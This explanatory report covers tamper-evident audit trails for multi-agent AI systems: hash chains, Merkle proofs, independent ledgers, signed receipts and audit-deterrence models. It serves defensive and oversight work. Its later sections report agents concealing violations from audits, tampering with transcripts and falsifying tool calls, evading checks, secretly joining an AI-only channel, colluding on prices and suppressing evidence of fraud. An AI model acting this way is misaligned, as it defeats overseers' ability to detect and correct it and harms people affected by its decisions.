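Suppose the hospital saved the root when the log had four records, and the log now has eight. In the larger tree, the old root is the hash of the left half, and a hash C covers records 5 to 8. The insurer supplies C, and the hospital checks that H(old root, C) equals the new root. If the insurer had altered record 2, the left half would have a different hash, and the insurer could not find a C that made the result match. Other sizes take more hashes. In Crosby and Wallach's example, the proof for a log that grows from three entries to seven contains five hashes. For a million records,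 the number is again about 20.

Consistency proofs also reveal when records have been deleted from the end of a log, which a hash chain does not. If the employee deletes records 3 and 4, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain that ends in a94b. Ma and Tsudik note that Bellare and Yee's scheme and Schneier and Kelsey's scheme both have this weakness, and that the attack is realistic because an intruder has most reason to delete the last entries before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey's logs end with a closing record, after which the machine erases its last key, so a finished log without a closing record is suspicious. This check doesn't work on a log that is still open, because its closing record hasn't been written yet.

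Ma and Tsudik propose combining each new signature into a single running signature and erasing the separate ones. An intruder who deletes the last ten entries cannot remove their contribution from the running signature, so it no longer matches the shortened log. In the basic version, however, an auditor must verify the entire log to check one entry.

With a Merkle tree, an outsider needs to keep only a root and the number of records it covered. If the hospital has the root for eight records and the insurer presents a log of six, the log is too short. The insurer could add new records until the log has nine, but it could not produce a consistency proof from the hospital's root to the new one. If the insurer deletes records 7 and 8 before anyone outside has a root that covers them, nobody can tell.

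Detecting tampering therefore depends as much on what outsiders do as on the mathematics. Crosby and Wallach require whoever submits an entry to forward the resulting signed root to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor to check each root. The auditors must also compare roots with each other, or the insurer could show the hospital one log and the regulator another. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* applies Merkle trees to public logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Anyone who has a signed timestamp from such a log can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence against the log's operator.

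### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder*, published in September 2026, combines these techniques in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. The prototype intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields: the action the model proposed, the rules the system checked, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

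The delegation field contains the hash of an event in the requesting agent's log. At the insurer, the medical-review agent's refusal would include the hash of the intake agent's assignment. Anyone who altered the assignment would also have to alter the medical-review agent's log.

The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It then hashes the tree's root, M(t), together with the result for the previous batch:

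R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

It publishes the 32-byte R(t) and a pointer to the previous batch on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. This is external anchoring, like sending a hash to the hospital. The operator keeps the events' contents encrypted, and each event has its own key. An auditor investigating three events can therefore receive the keys to only those three. However, a court that obtained the batch's key could derive the keys to all 100 events.

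To test the design, its developers edited, deleted and swapped events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine positions. It missed them at the last event, because each event's hash is stored in the event after it, and the last event had none after it. Adding the Merkle trees revealed these changes at all ten positions. An operator can also fork the log by keeping two versions that share a beginning and then diverge. Each version passes its own checks, so only anchoring revealed the fork. These perfect scores are due more to how hashes work than to the test, and they assume that the auditor can obtain the records and proofs. If the operator loses the log's contents, the blockchain shows that the log existed but cannot restore it.

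The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain logging in the same test. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes the full amounts as overhead, although plain logging alone took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the system seals a batch and signs a blockchain transaction at every hundredth event. Most of the workload was synthetic, but five recorded runs of a coding agent showed the same pattern.

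Anchoring costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The developers based these figures on assumed prices and the computing work they measured over 100 transactions on a test network. The insurer would pay 23 cents a day on the cheaper network or $689 on Ethereum. Its messages would fill a batch of 100 about every 14 minutes, and the insurer could alter those records until the batch was anchored. Batches of ten would cut the interval to about 86 seconds and cost $2.30 a day on the cheaper network. An operator could also delay anchoring on purpose, so someone has to watch for late anchors.

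Many operators could do without a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* concedes that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a transparency log of the kind used for website certificates. The insurer and the hospital can exchange hashes at almost no cost. A public anchor would be more useful to a claimant, who has no such agreement with the insurer, provided that the insurer still has to hand over the records.

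### The IETF draft on agent audit trails

An outside auditor also needs to know what the records mean and how to recompute their hashes. Two programs can write the same record with its fields in a different order, which would change the hash. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format for agent logs that fixes both the fields and their exact encoding. The version of 19 August requires twelve fields. For the intake agent's assignment, they might look like this:

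| Fields | Content |
|---|---|
| `record_id`, `session_id` | Random identifiers for the record and the session |
| `timestamp` | 10 March, 09:14:07 UTC |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | Intake agent, version 2.1.0 |
| `action_type` | Delegation |
| `action_detail` | The recipient, its trust level and a hash of the task description |
| `outcome` | Success |
| `trust_level` | L2, on a scale from L0 to L4: an authority has vouched for the agent's identity |
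| `record_phase` | Written before the action |
| `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | The identifier and hash of the previous record |

Signatures are optional. Each session's closing record contains a hash that covers the session's chain. Sharif recommends storing the hash in a separate append-only system, where it would reveal if someone later cut records from the chain.

The format stores the text of a task only as a hash and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. An operator that needs the text has to store it elsewhere, since the hash can only confirm that a surviving copy matches the original. The draft also describes how to delete a record's content while keeping its hash.

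The field `record_phase` shows whether a record was made before or after an action. If the insurer logs a rule check only after the payment has gone out, the record cannot prove that the check came first. Under the draft, systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must make a record before any action that moves money, changes an outside system or delegates work, and should make another afterwards. The software that writes the log also fills in this field, so it could label a late record as an early one. A timestamp from an independent service would help, because if it is earlier than the bank's time for the payment, the record must have existed before the money moved.

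*Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Sharif, of CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and the IETF asks readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress. There are also competing proposals. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) was published in September. An operator can adopt the fields in *Agent Audit Trail* now but should expect to convert its logs if the IETF settles on something else.

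### What tamper evidence costs

Aegis, the tool in *Auditable Agents*, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds to a tool call. This is far longer than the delay for *Agent Flight Recorder* because it covers the rule check as well as the record. Over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. The delay includes extracting the text of the call, sending it to the checking program and back, classifying it and applying the rules. The same process writes signed, hash-chained records.

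| Source | Work for each record | Time for each record | Total at the insurer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Format, hash and batch | 0.048 ms | 0.5 seconds |
| Sharif | Format, hash and sign | About 2 ms | 20 seconds |
| *Auditable Agents* | Check against rules and record | 8.3 ms | 83 seconds |

The figures come from different programs doing different work, so they can't be used to rank the designs. *Auditable Agents* says a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, and even the longest delay is small by comparison. The logs also need little storage. Sharif estimates 10 to 20 MB a day for 10,000 records, which is at most about as much as the insurer's messages take up. Protecting the keys and finding outsiders who will store and compare hashes for years are likely to burden an operator more than the computing does.

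### False and missing records

All of these methods show that a record hasn't changed since the harness wrote it, or at least since an outsider received a hash that covers it, but they don't show that the record was true. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who controls the logging machine can make it write anything, and Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious participant can submit garbage. If the harness logs that the medical-review agent read the hospital's letter when it did not, the chain preserves that false statement. Researchers have got false records past this kind of protection. An outside timestamp stops the insurer from inventing the record in July and dating it March, but the insurer could still write a false record in March.

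The methods do not show that the log is complete either. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record. Numbering the records reveals a later deletion, but not a message that the harness never logged. If the harness does not log the intake agent's assignment, the next message gets the number the assignment would have had, and every hash, signature and published root still matches.

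## Why a log should not be written only by the system it describes

If the harness never logged a message, an investigator can find it only by comparing the log with a record that the harness did not write. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a record adds. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did.

### What sixteen harnesses record

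Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including Codex, OpenHands and Gemini CLI. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only an append-only log that the framework itself writes. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave the remaining one partial credit.

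An operator could easily add a hash chain to any of these frameworks, so Dai and colleagues tested whether that would help. They modified Aider, a coding harness, to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model never said. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

Records also lose content when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model had sent, and 19 of the 28 records lacked at least one. SWE-agent did not run the rejected calls, so the records still showed what the agent had done. But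 they did not show everything the model had tried to do, and an investigator would have seen no sign that anything was missing. Such faults were rare in the other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### What readers can tell from a record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could make up for this. They ran fourteen programming tasks twice in each of five harnesses, using Claude Sonnet 5. They repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4, and the runs in three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. Eight tasks reproduced failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in public software. Three AI models and a panel of volunteers then read the records and answered questions about what the agent had done, what the fault was, and whether anyone had altered the record.

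The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of the runs when they had the record, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. For the question about alterations, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one entry in each copy. They refined these changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one.

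| Reader | Altered records called altered | Genuine records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five genuine records. Sonnet 5 was best at telling altered records from genuine ones, yet it missed half of the alterations. Newer models may notice more clumsy edits, but a cleanly removed reply may leave no sign. When Dai and colleagues asked Sonnet 5 directly whether Aider's records were faithful, it called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 faithful ones. It flagged all 14 records with the invented test result, but when they asked it only what had happened in those runs, it quoted the invented sentence every time as the agent's own report.

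The models also overrated their evidence. They had to mark which of their quotations had support beyond the agent's own words, and the share they marked was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical rule found. If the insurer asked a model to review the log of a disputed claim, the model might well give the right answer but overstate how much of the log had independent support.

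### How a second writer works

A second writer is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. A harness cannot avoid calling the model or acting on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues recorded events at those two points. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, copied every request from the harness to the model and every reply. Another program logged each process that started, its exit code (a number that shows whether it succeeded), and each file that changed. Together these entries form a ledger that the harness cannot write to.

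Afterwards, a program divides the ledger and the harness's record into units, such as one reply or one tool result, and compares them in both directions. A unit that appears only in the ledger is one the harness omitted. A unit that appears only in the record is one the harness invented or changed. At the insurer, the comparison might produce this:

| Message | Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
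|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent assigns the review | Surgery on 3 May | Surgery on 3 March | Changed |
| Medical-review agent queries the date | Present | Absent | Omitted |
| Intake agent confirms the date | Absent | Present | Invented |
| Medical-review agent refuses the claim | Present | Identical | None |

The comparison does not require anyone to judge which passages look suspicious, but it needs a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds, such as an error notice.

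A message between two of the insurer's agents would pass through the proxy twice, first as output from the intake agent's model and then as input to the medical-review agent's model. If the harness changed the date in between, the ledger would contain both versions. The insurer would have to add a check for such changes, because the program that Dai and colleagues tested does not verify the prompts a harness writes. If the agents used OpenAI's encrypted multi-agent messages, the proxy could record only ciphertext.

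### How well the comparison worked

The most convincing test used the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, for which Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before any of the records existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 clean records, but these were SWE-agent records that really lacked tool calls. To make sure the rules were not too lax, Dai and colleagues also compared clean records with the ledgers of unrelated runs, and the program flagged every one.

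In another test, on 115 altered records from the DeepSeek runs, the comparison reported 109 alterations. The false alarms are harder to interpret because Dai and colleagues added exemptions after reading the records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. With the added exemptions, it flagged one. Most of the 37 involved a run's last tool result, which the harness never sends back to the model and which therefore never reaches the proxy. An operator that sets up a second writer for an unfamiliar harness should expect many false alarms until it has worked out the exemptions.

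Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to insert one invented entry into each of 100 records without being caught. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same record and passed, because the program checked only whether the text had occurred. After a small repair, a stricter version that lets each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original had flagged none.

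A harness can also give the model the same false information it writes in its record. The proxy then copies it into the ledger, so the two accounts agree. Dai and colleagues tested this by having a harness report failed tests as passed. The exit codes exposed the false reports in all 11 runs where they occurred. However, an exit code shows only that a program failed. If the insurer's harness gave the medical-review agent a hospital letter with the wrong date, every program involved might still exit without an error.

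The method assumes an honest operator, since whoever runs the proxy could rewrite the ledger. The provider has its own copy of the calls, which the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 test, and each matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. An insurer with zero data retention would not have this outside check. Under ordinary 30-day retention, the provider's copy of a message from March would be gone before the July complaint, so the insurer would have to compare it with the ledger within the 30 days and keep the result.

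These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, run by a single operator. Nobody has yet shown that the comparison works as well on claims that stay open for weeks.

### Recording the true sender

A complete log can still record the wrong agent as responsible. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alzahrani and Alaskar, 2026) tested Connexin, a system the researchers had built for teams of agents in clinical research. Each agent runs in its own isolated container and can reach the others only through a relay. For each message, the relay checks whether the sender may send that kind of message to that recipient, then writes an entry in the audit log. Connexin had passed its own tests, but those covered only normal operation.

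Alzahrani and Alaskar assumed that an attacker had taken full control of one agent, for instance through hidden instructions in a document. They tried eleven kinds of misconduct against Connexin, 100 times each. Connexin blocked all 500 attempts to bypass the relay or break its routing rules. But the compromised agent succeeded in all 600 attempts to impersonate another agent, interfere with its messages, resend old requests, read the audit log or reach the internet. A twelfth kind, sending a message without credentials, did not apply because Connexin had no credentials.

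The relay accepted the sender's name written in each message without checking it. It therefore logged all 100 impersonations under the innocent agent's name, and it logged nothing when the attacker read another agent's messages. Alzahrani and Alaskar argue that a wrong log that people trust is arguably worse than a missing one. At the insurer, an investigator with such a log might rewrite the intake agent's instructions when the medical-review agent was at fault.

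The repair took about 80 lines of code. Each agent received its own secret credential, and the relay now identifies the sender by that credential and rejects any message that gives a different name. The relay also restricts each agent to its own messages, refuses repeated requests and blocks agents from accessing the audit log. The containers no longer have a route to the internet. This version blocked all 1,200 attempts. When the relay refuses a request, it logs both the claimed name and the credential's real owner, so the log also shows who tried to impersonate whom.

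Passing a 1 KB message through the repaired relay took a median of 0.53 milliseconds longer than sending it directly, compared with 0.29 milliseconds for the original relay. At the insurer's 10,000 messages a day, the repaired relay would add about five seconds in total. The experiment used two agents, a scripted attacker and no language model, so it shows what a hijacked agent could do but doesn't measure how often that would happen. It also assumed that the relay was trustworthy.

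### How an innocent party can disprove an accusation

Credentials let the relay identify a sender, but they do not prove the sender's identity to an outsider, because whoever runs the relay can write any name in the log. This matters most when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose the hospital's agent tells the intake agent that the surgery took place on 3 March. After the complaint in July, the insurer says the hospital's message gave 3 May.

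Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a protocol for disputes like this between computers whose owners do not trust each other. Each computer has its own signing key and keeps its own log as a hash chain:

h(k) = H(h(k−1), s(k), t(k), H(c(k)))

Here s(k) is the entry's number, t(k) is its type, such as "sent" or "received", and c(k) is its content. The exchange between the hospital and the insurer would go as follows:

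1. The hospital's agent logs the message and sends it with a signature on the new entry's number and hash.
2. The insurer's agent checks the signature and logs the message as received.
3. The insurer's agent returns a receipt with its own previous hash and a signature on its new entry's number and hash.

In July, the hospital can ask the insurer for a message giving 3 May, signed by the hospital. The insurer cannot produce one, because only the hospital's key could have signed it. The hospital can also show the receipt. Anyone can use the formula to check that the original message matches the hash the insurer signed, and that a message with 3 May does not. The insurer's signature therefore confirms that it logged 3 March.

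For this defence, the hospital has to keep the receipt and either the message or its hash. An independent reviewer would also need the public keys in use in March. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) proposes storing all the evidence for an event as one bundle that a reviewer can check without access to either party's systems. They accept only the receiver's signature as proof of receipt, because a successful transmission or an entry in the sender's log does not show that the message arrived. Each organisation also has to keep its old public keys and a record of when it replaced or revoked them.

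Haeberlen and colleagues add witnesses, other computers that regularly fetch a participant's log and run its inputs through a reference copy of the software. If the outputs differ, the witnesses have proof of a fault. This works only if the same inputs always give the same outputs. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a rerun could differ from the log even without a fault. The signed receipts therefore carry over to AI agents much better than the automatic fault detection.

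In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), each signed message cites the messages it acts on. The refusal would cite the intake agent's assignment, which would cite the hospital's message. An auditor can follow the citations back from the refusal, and the signatures prevent anyone from inserting a message in someone else's name. Du and Chen forged entries in two versions of the same record. In the version without signatures, the forgeries put the blame on an innocent party in all 450 trials. In the signed version, their program discarded every forged entry and reached the same verdict as before the forgery.

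Audita gives each participant a range of responsibility between 0 and 1. For instance, if two commands would each have caused the harm alone, each sender gets 0.5. When someone deletes messages, the range widens to cover what the missing messages might have contained, and the program identifies the author of each one. In 450 deletion tests, the range always included the correct value. The insurer's routine deletions would presumably also widen the range, which could leave its own agents under suspicion for longer.

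Signatures don't protect an innocent agent from every kind of framing. An attacker with a valid key can arrange to cause harm whenever a certain innocent message arrives, which makes that message a real cause of the harm. Du and Chen's attackers did this in all 600 simulated incidents. Audita still did not find the innocent sender at fault, because it assigns fault only to participants whose own signed messages break a duty registered beforehand. Under this rule, the hospital could have helped cause the refusal by sending a correct date without being at fault.

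This protection holds only if nobody steals a signing key and all coordination passes through the recorded channel. Du and Chen tested only simulated incidents. When they moved 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel, some of the responsibility became invisible, although their program still blamed no innocent party. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) similarly concedes that harm done outside signed interactions can be traced to an agent only through conventional evidence.

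A signature does not make a message true, so *PCM* (2026) also attaches log records to each message to support its claims. For example, an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order would have to include records that support the request. A separate program holds the signing keys, so no agent has one. For now, organisations that want any of these safeguards have to add them themselves. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) points out that messages in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, have no fields that would reveal a change to their content.

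### One trail across several organisations

Even if every organisation signs its messages, an investigator still has to find the records that belong to one case. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

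In their proposal to the IETF, the user, the agents and the outside services each record their own behaviour. Every request carries a shared case number and a reference to the event that led to it, so an auditor can put the separate records together later. There are four types of record:

| Record | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, answers and approvals | The claimant asks for physiotherapy |
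| Action | What an agent did, recorded where it took effect | The hospital's system releases a letter |
| Delegation | Who gave which authority to whom, and its limits | The intake agent lets another agent read the letter for one hour |
| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do | A claims handler approves a payment |

The outside service is a second writer because it records the request it received, not the agent's description of it. If the intake agent's log omits the request for the letter, the hospital's log still has it. An auditing service independent of the parties it records signs the records and registers them in a public or shared transparency log. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow agents to run their own stores and exchange records directly, but this requires more trust in their operators.

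The claimant benefits most if the user's side keeps a record too. *VCT* (2026) describes the imbalance when one party presents AI records and the other cannot tell whether they are genuine or complete. A claimant with an independent copy of the request and the answer could at least challenge the insurer's version of those two messages.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. Linked records also create privacy risks. The case number lets companies connect a person's activity across services, and the chain of references reveals how many parties took part. The transparency log can hold hashes instead of conversations, but each registration still reveals when an interaction took place. The draft proposes different identifiers for different services, or encryption that only a chosen auditor can open.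 Most of the record formats do not exist yet, and the draft lists them as possible future work.

### The cost of a second copy

An operator that deletes messages to protect people could reasonably object that a second writer doubles the number of copies. This is about right for storage. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. It took up 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step, and Dai and colleagues saved each version. At those ratios, the insurer's 600 MB of messages would need a ledger of about 650 MB or 1.7 GB, and either would cost very little to store.

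A stronger objection is that a second store adds exposure. If each of two separate stores has a 6% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that a thief gets into at least one is 11.6%. The stores hold mostly the same messages, so the number of people affected would not double. But the ledger may also contain tool results, such as the full text of the hospital's letter. The insurer could reduce this risk by storing hashes instead of some of the text or by deleting the ledger sooner.

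The objection is weaker between organisations. The hospital and the insurer each already have the message, and a signed hash in PeerReview takes up 156 bytes. Even if all 10,000 of the insurer's daily messages needed one, the hashes would add about 1.6 MB a day and reveal almost nothing to a thief.

The insurer can most easily justify a second copy for messages that could determine whether a claim is paid or refused, because the claimant would otherwise have to rely on the insurer's account. If the insurer wants to keep only one copy of those messages for long, it should keep the second writer's, because the harness's copy could contain the error or omission in dispute.

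## Whether disappearing messages can hide misconduct and collusion

Even a second writer's copy deters nobody if the insurer deletes it before anyone looks. The prospect of an audit deters a violation when the expected loss exceeds the gain:

p × s × L > g

Here p is the chance of an audit, s is the chance that the evidence survives until then, L is the loss if the audit finds the violation, and g is the gain from committing it. Suppose the medical-review agent earns a point for each claim it closes quickly and can save time by skipping the hospital's letter, so g = 1. The insurer audits one claim in ten (p = 0.1) and deducts 20 points for a skipped letter (L = 20). If the evidence always survives (s = 1), the expected loss from skipping the letter is 2 points, which is more than the gain. If it survives in only 40% of cases (s = 0.4), the expected loss is 0.8 points, so the agent comes out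 ahead on average by skipping the letter.

With the exponential audit delay used earlier, which has a mean of 45 days, keeping messages for 30 days makes s about 0.49 and the expected loss 0.97 points, which is just too little. Either keeping them for 32 days or auditing 11% of claims instead of 10% would be enough. An operator can therefore make up for fairly short retention by auditing more often or sooner. But if nobody ever stored the message and no other record reveals the violation, s = 0 and the expected loss is zero, however often or soon the operator audits and however large the penalty.

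### Why more audits can lead to more concealment

The condition treats s as fixed, but an agent may be able to lower it. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and how much to conceal the unauthorised one. For example, the agent might rewrite a command history or move a step to a part of the system with weaker logging. The provider chooses the checks at random and sets the size of the penalty.

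As an invented example, suppose an agent gains 3 from a violation and loses 20 if caught. It can give up 1 to reduce the evidence's chance of surviving from 100% to 25%. If p is the chance of being caught when the evidence survives, an open violation is worth 3 − 20p on average, a concealed one is worth 2 − 5p, and obeying is worth 0.

| Audit rate | Open violation | Concealed violation | Agent's best choice | Chance of catching it |
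|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1.75 | Violate openly | 5% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.5 | Violate and conceal | 2.5% |
| 20% | −1 | 1 | Violate and conceal | 5% |
| 50% | −7 | −0.5 | Obey | No violation |

Doubling the audit rate from 5% to 10% halves the chance of catching this agent, because concealment is now worthwhile. An insurer that counted only the violations it caught might think its agents had improved. Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing makes agents that still break the rules conceal more, and that this can lower the chance of catching them. These agents can also do more harm to others. Stronger auditing still deters agents that have less to gain from breaking the rules.

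In the example, an open violation stops being worthwhile at an audit rate of 3/20, or 15%, and a concealed one at 2/(0.25 × 20), or 40%, so the insurer has to audit more than 40% of the time to deter both. A penalty ten times as large would lower the 40% threshold to 4%, so a provider that can raise penalties freely can rely on rare audits. Gans and Holden find that this works for every type of agent if some evidence survives concealment and the agent cannot learn beforehand whether an audit will happen. But if an agent can erase all the evidence for less than it gains, no audit rate or penalty will deter it. The provider then has to secure better evidence, reduce the gain or make concealment harder.

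A deletion timer can erase evidence without any effort from the agent. Suppose the insurer keeps records of tool calls for six months but never stores messages. An agent could put the compromising part of a plan in a message, and auditing the tool calls more often would not reveal it. The insurer could restore some deterrence by checking a random sample of messages before deleting them.

Random selection has to be hard to predict. If the insurer always audited claims whose numbers ended in 7, an agent that noticed could behave properly on those claims alone. An agent gains more from knowing which claims will be audited when the penalty is severe, so Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to agents that try to predict them.

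Gans and Holden apply the model to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks, and most of those the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any of its models. The agents expected to be disqualified if a check caught them cheating, but they would have lost only the credit for the task. They had little hope of earning that credit honestly, so cheating was never worse than stopping. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden blame the small penalty and a grader fixed in advance, which the agents had reason to study, rather than lost evidence. On their account, keeping the messages longer would not have deterred the agents, but giving them credit for stopping might have.

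### Whether a penalty means anything to a model

A deduction of 20 points matters only if it changes what the model does. During training, a provider can make violations less likely by penalising the ones it detects. The insurer rents a finished model, so it cannot do this. It can announce a penalty in the prompt, but Gans and Holden note that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its options. In practice, the provider has most control over L, while the insurer controls p and s.

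OpenAI's agents did respond to a penalty they expected. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify those that had cheated, although OpenAI ran no such check. At least 20% of the agents in the data expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, all apparently small tests. One agent dropped a planned manipulation after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%, which is close to the calculation in the deterrence condition.

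However, these agents reasoned mostly about their scores. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to evade automated checks but only rare and weak signs that agents considered whether people would detect them. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. A penalty that falls on someone else, such as a lawsuit against the insurer, may therefore do little to deter an agent unless training has taught it to take such penalties into account.

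Some agents were also willing to fail their own tasks to get information for the others. One with a very large budget left hesitated to give up its chance, but agreed after other agents urged it to. Punishing one agent does little to deter it if it values the group's success, so g has to include what the other agents gain.

Telling a model that a message will disappear might change its behaviour. *Even the AI I use every day called some of these transcripts*, a preliminary post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test in which models received a hidden request to join an AI-only channel by replying "42". One turn later, they were asked plainly what had happened. Some had joined and did not disclose it, most often when the request said the message would disappear. This evidence is weak because the post shows complete results for only four of 20 models and replying "42" had no consequences.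 Still, it suggests that operators should test how their agents behave when the agents know about the retention period.

Companies respond to fines more predictably than models do, but they may profit from what their agents do. The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. They were instructed to maximise profit, and were neither told to break rules nor forbidden to. The agents refused a customer a refund and colluded on prices, and Soltes concludes that they did so deliberately. *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) describes another simulation, in which agents with a similar goal suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime in most cases to protect the company. An operator that benefits from such conduct has little reason to look for it. The operator also decides how long the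 agents' messages last, so it controls evidence that could lead to it being fined.

### What deletion removes and what full retention cannot supply

An analyst can detect some collusion only by comparing many conversations. Suppose the intake agent uses a harmless phrase in 2% of claims, and the medical-review agent approves 76% of those claims but 70% of the others. No single message looks wrong. The insurer handles 250 claims a day, so about five contain the phrase.

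An analyst needs about 400 claims with the phrase, or about 80 days of messages, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Thirty days of messages contain only 150 such claims, which lowers the chance of detection to about 40%. An analyst who does not know the phrase and has to test 1,000 candidates needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and so needs about 250 days of messages. Even then, the difference might have an innocent explanation, such as the intake agent using the phrase mainly for simple claims. The insurer could keep a running count of phrases after deleting the text, but only of those it had thought to count beforehand.

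The Hugging Face investigation shows how much fuller records can add. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the agents' relevant activity. With about 1,300, they identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 sampled messages and could reconstruct how the agents' joint projects had developed. They also discovered the falsified tool calls at this stage, partly because they ran a new search. If a timer had deleted three-quarters of the transcripts, investigators would probably have had a much vaguer account of who organised what.

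Keeping every record does not guarantee that overseers can detect misconduct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, notes that the planning behind a decision is spread across several agents' contexts, so no single log contains all of it. An agent may also act on reasons it never wrote down. If two agents' rewards favour the same outcome, they can coordinate while exchanging only neutral messages, and even a complete archive would contain no agreement between them.

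Denamganaï (2026) explains in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* that, in theory, agents that share a secure private code can defeat any monitor that reads only their messages. In an experiment reported in *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that covert coordination can survive inspection of every message. An operator therefore cannot justify keeping messages for a long time by promising that the records will expose all collusion. Whether the records help depends on what else the operator kept and how it tests them.

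### Recording non-verbal exchanges

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text, and tested it in simulated auctions. Some bidders belonged to a cartel that tried to keep bids low, and one member could pass a numerical state to another before it bid. The system stored each state and linked it to the resulting public bid with a shared identifier.

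The monitor learns what innocent exchanges look like and needs no examples of collusion. It makes three checks in order:

1. It measures how unusual the numerical state is compared with innocent ones from the same context.
2. It compares the receiver's likely bids with those in a matched run in which the system blocked the state or replaced it with a neutral one.
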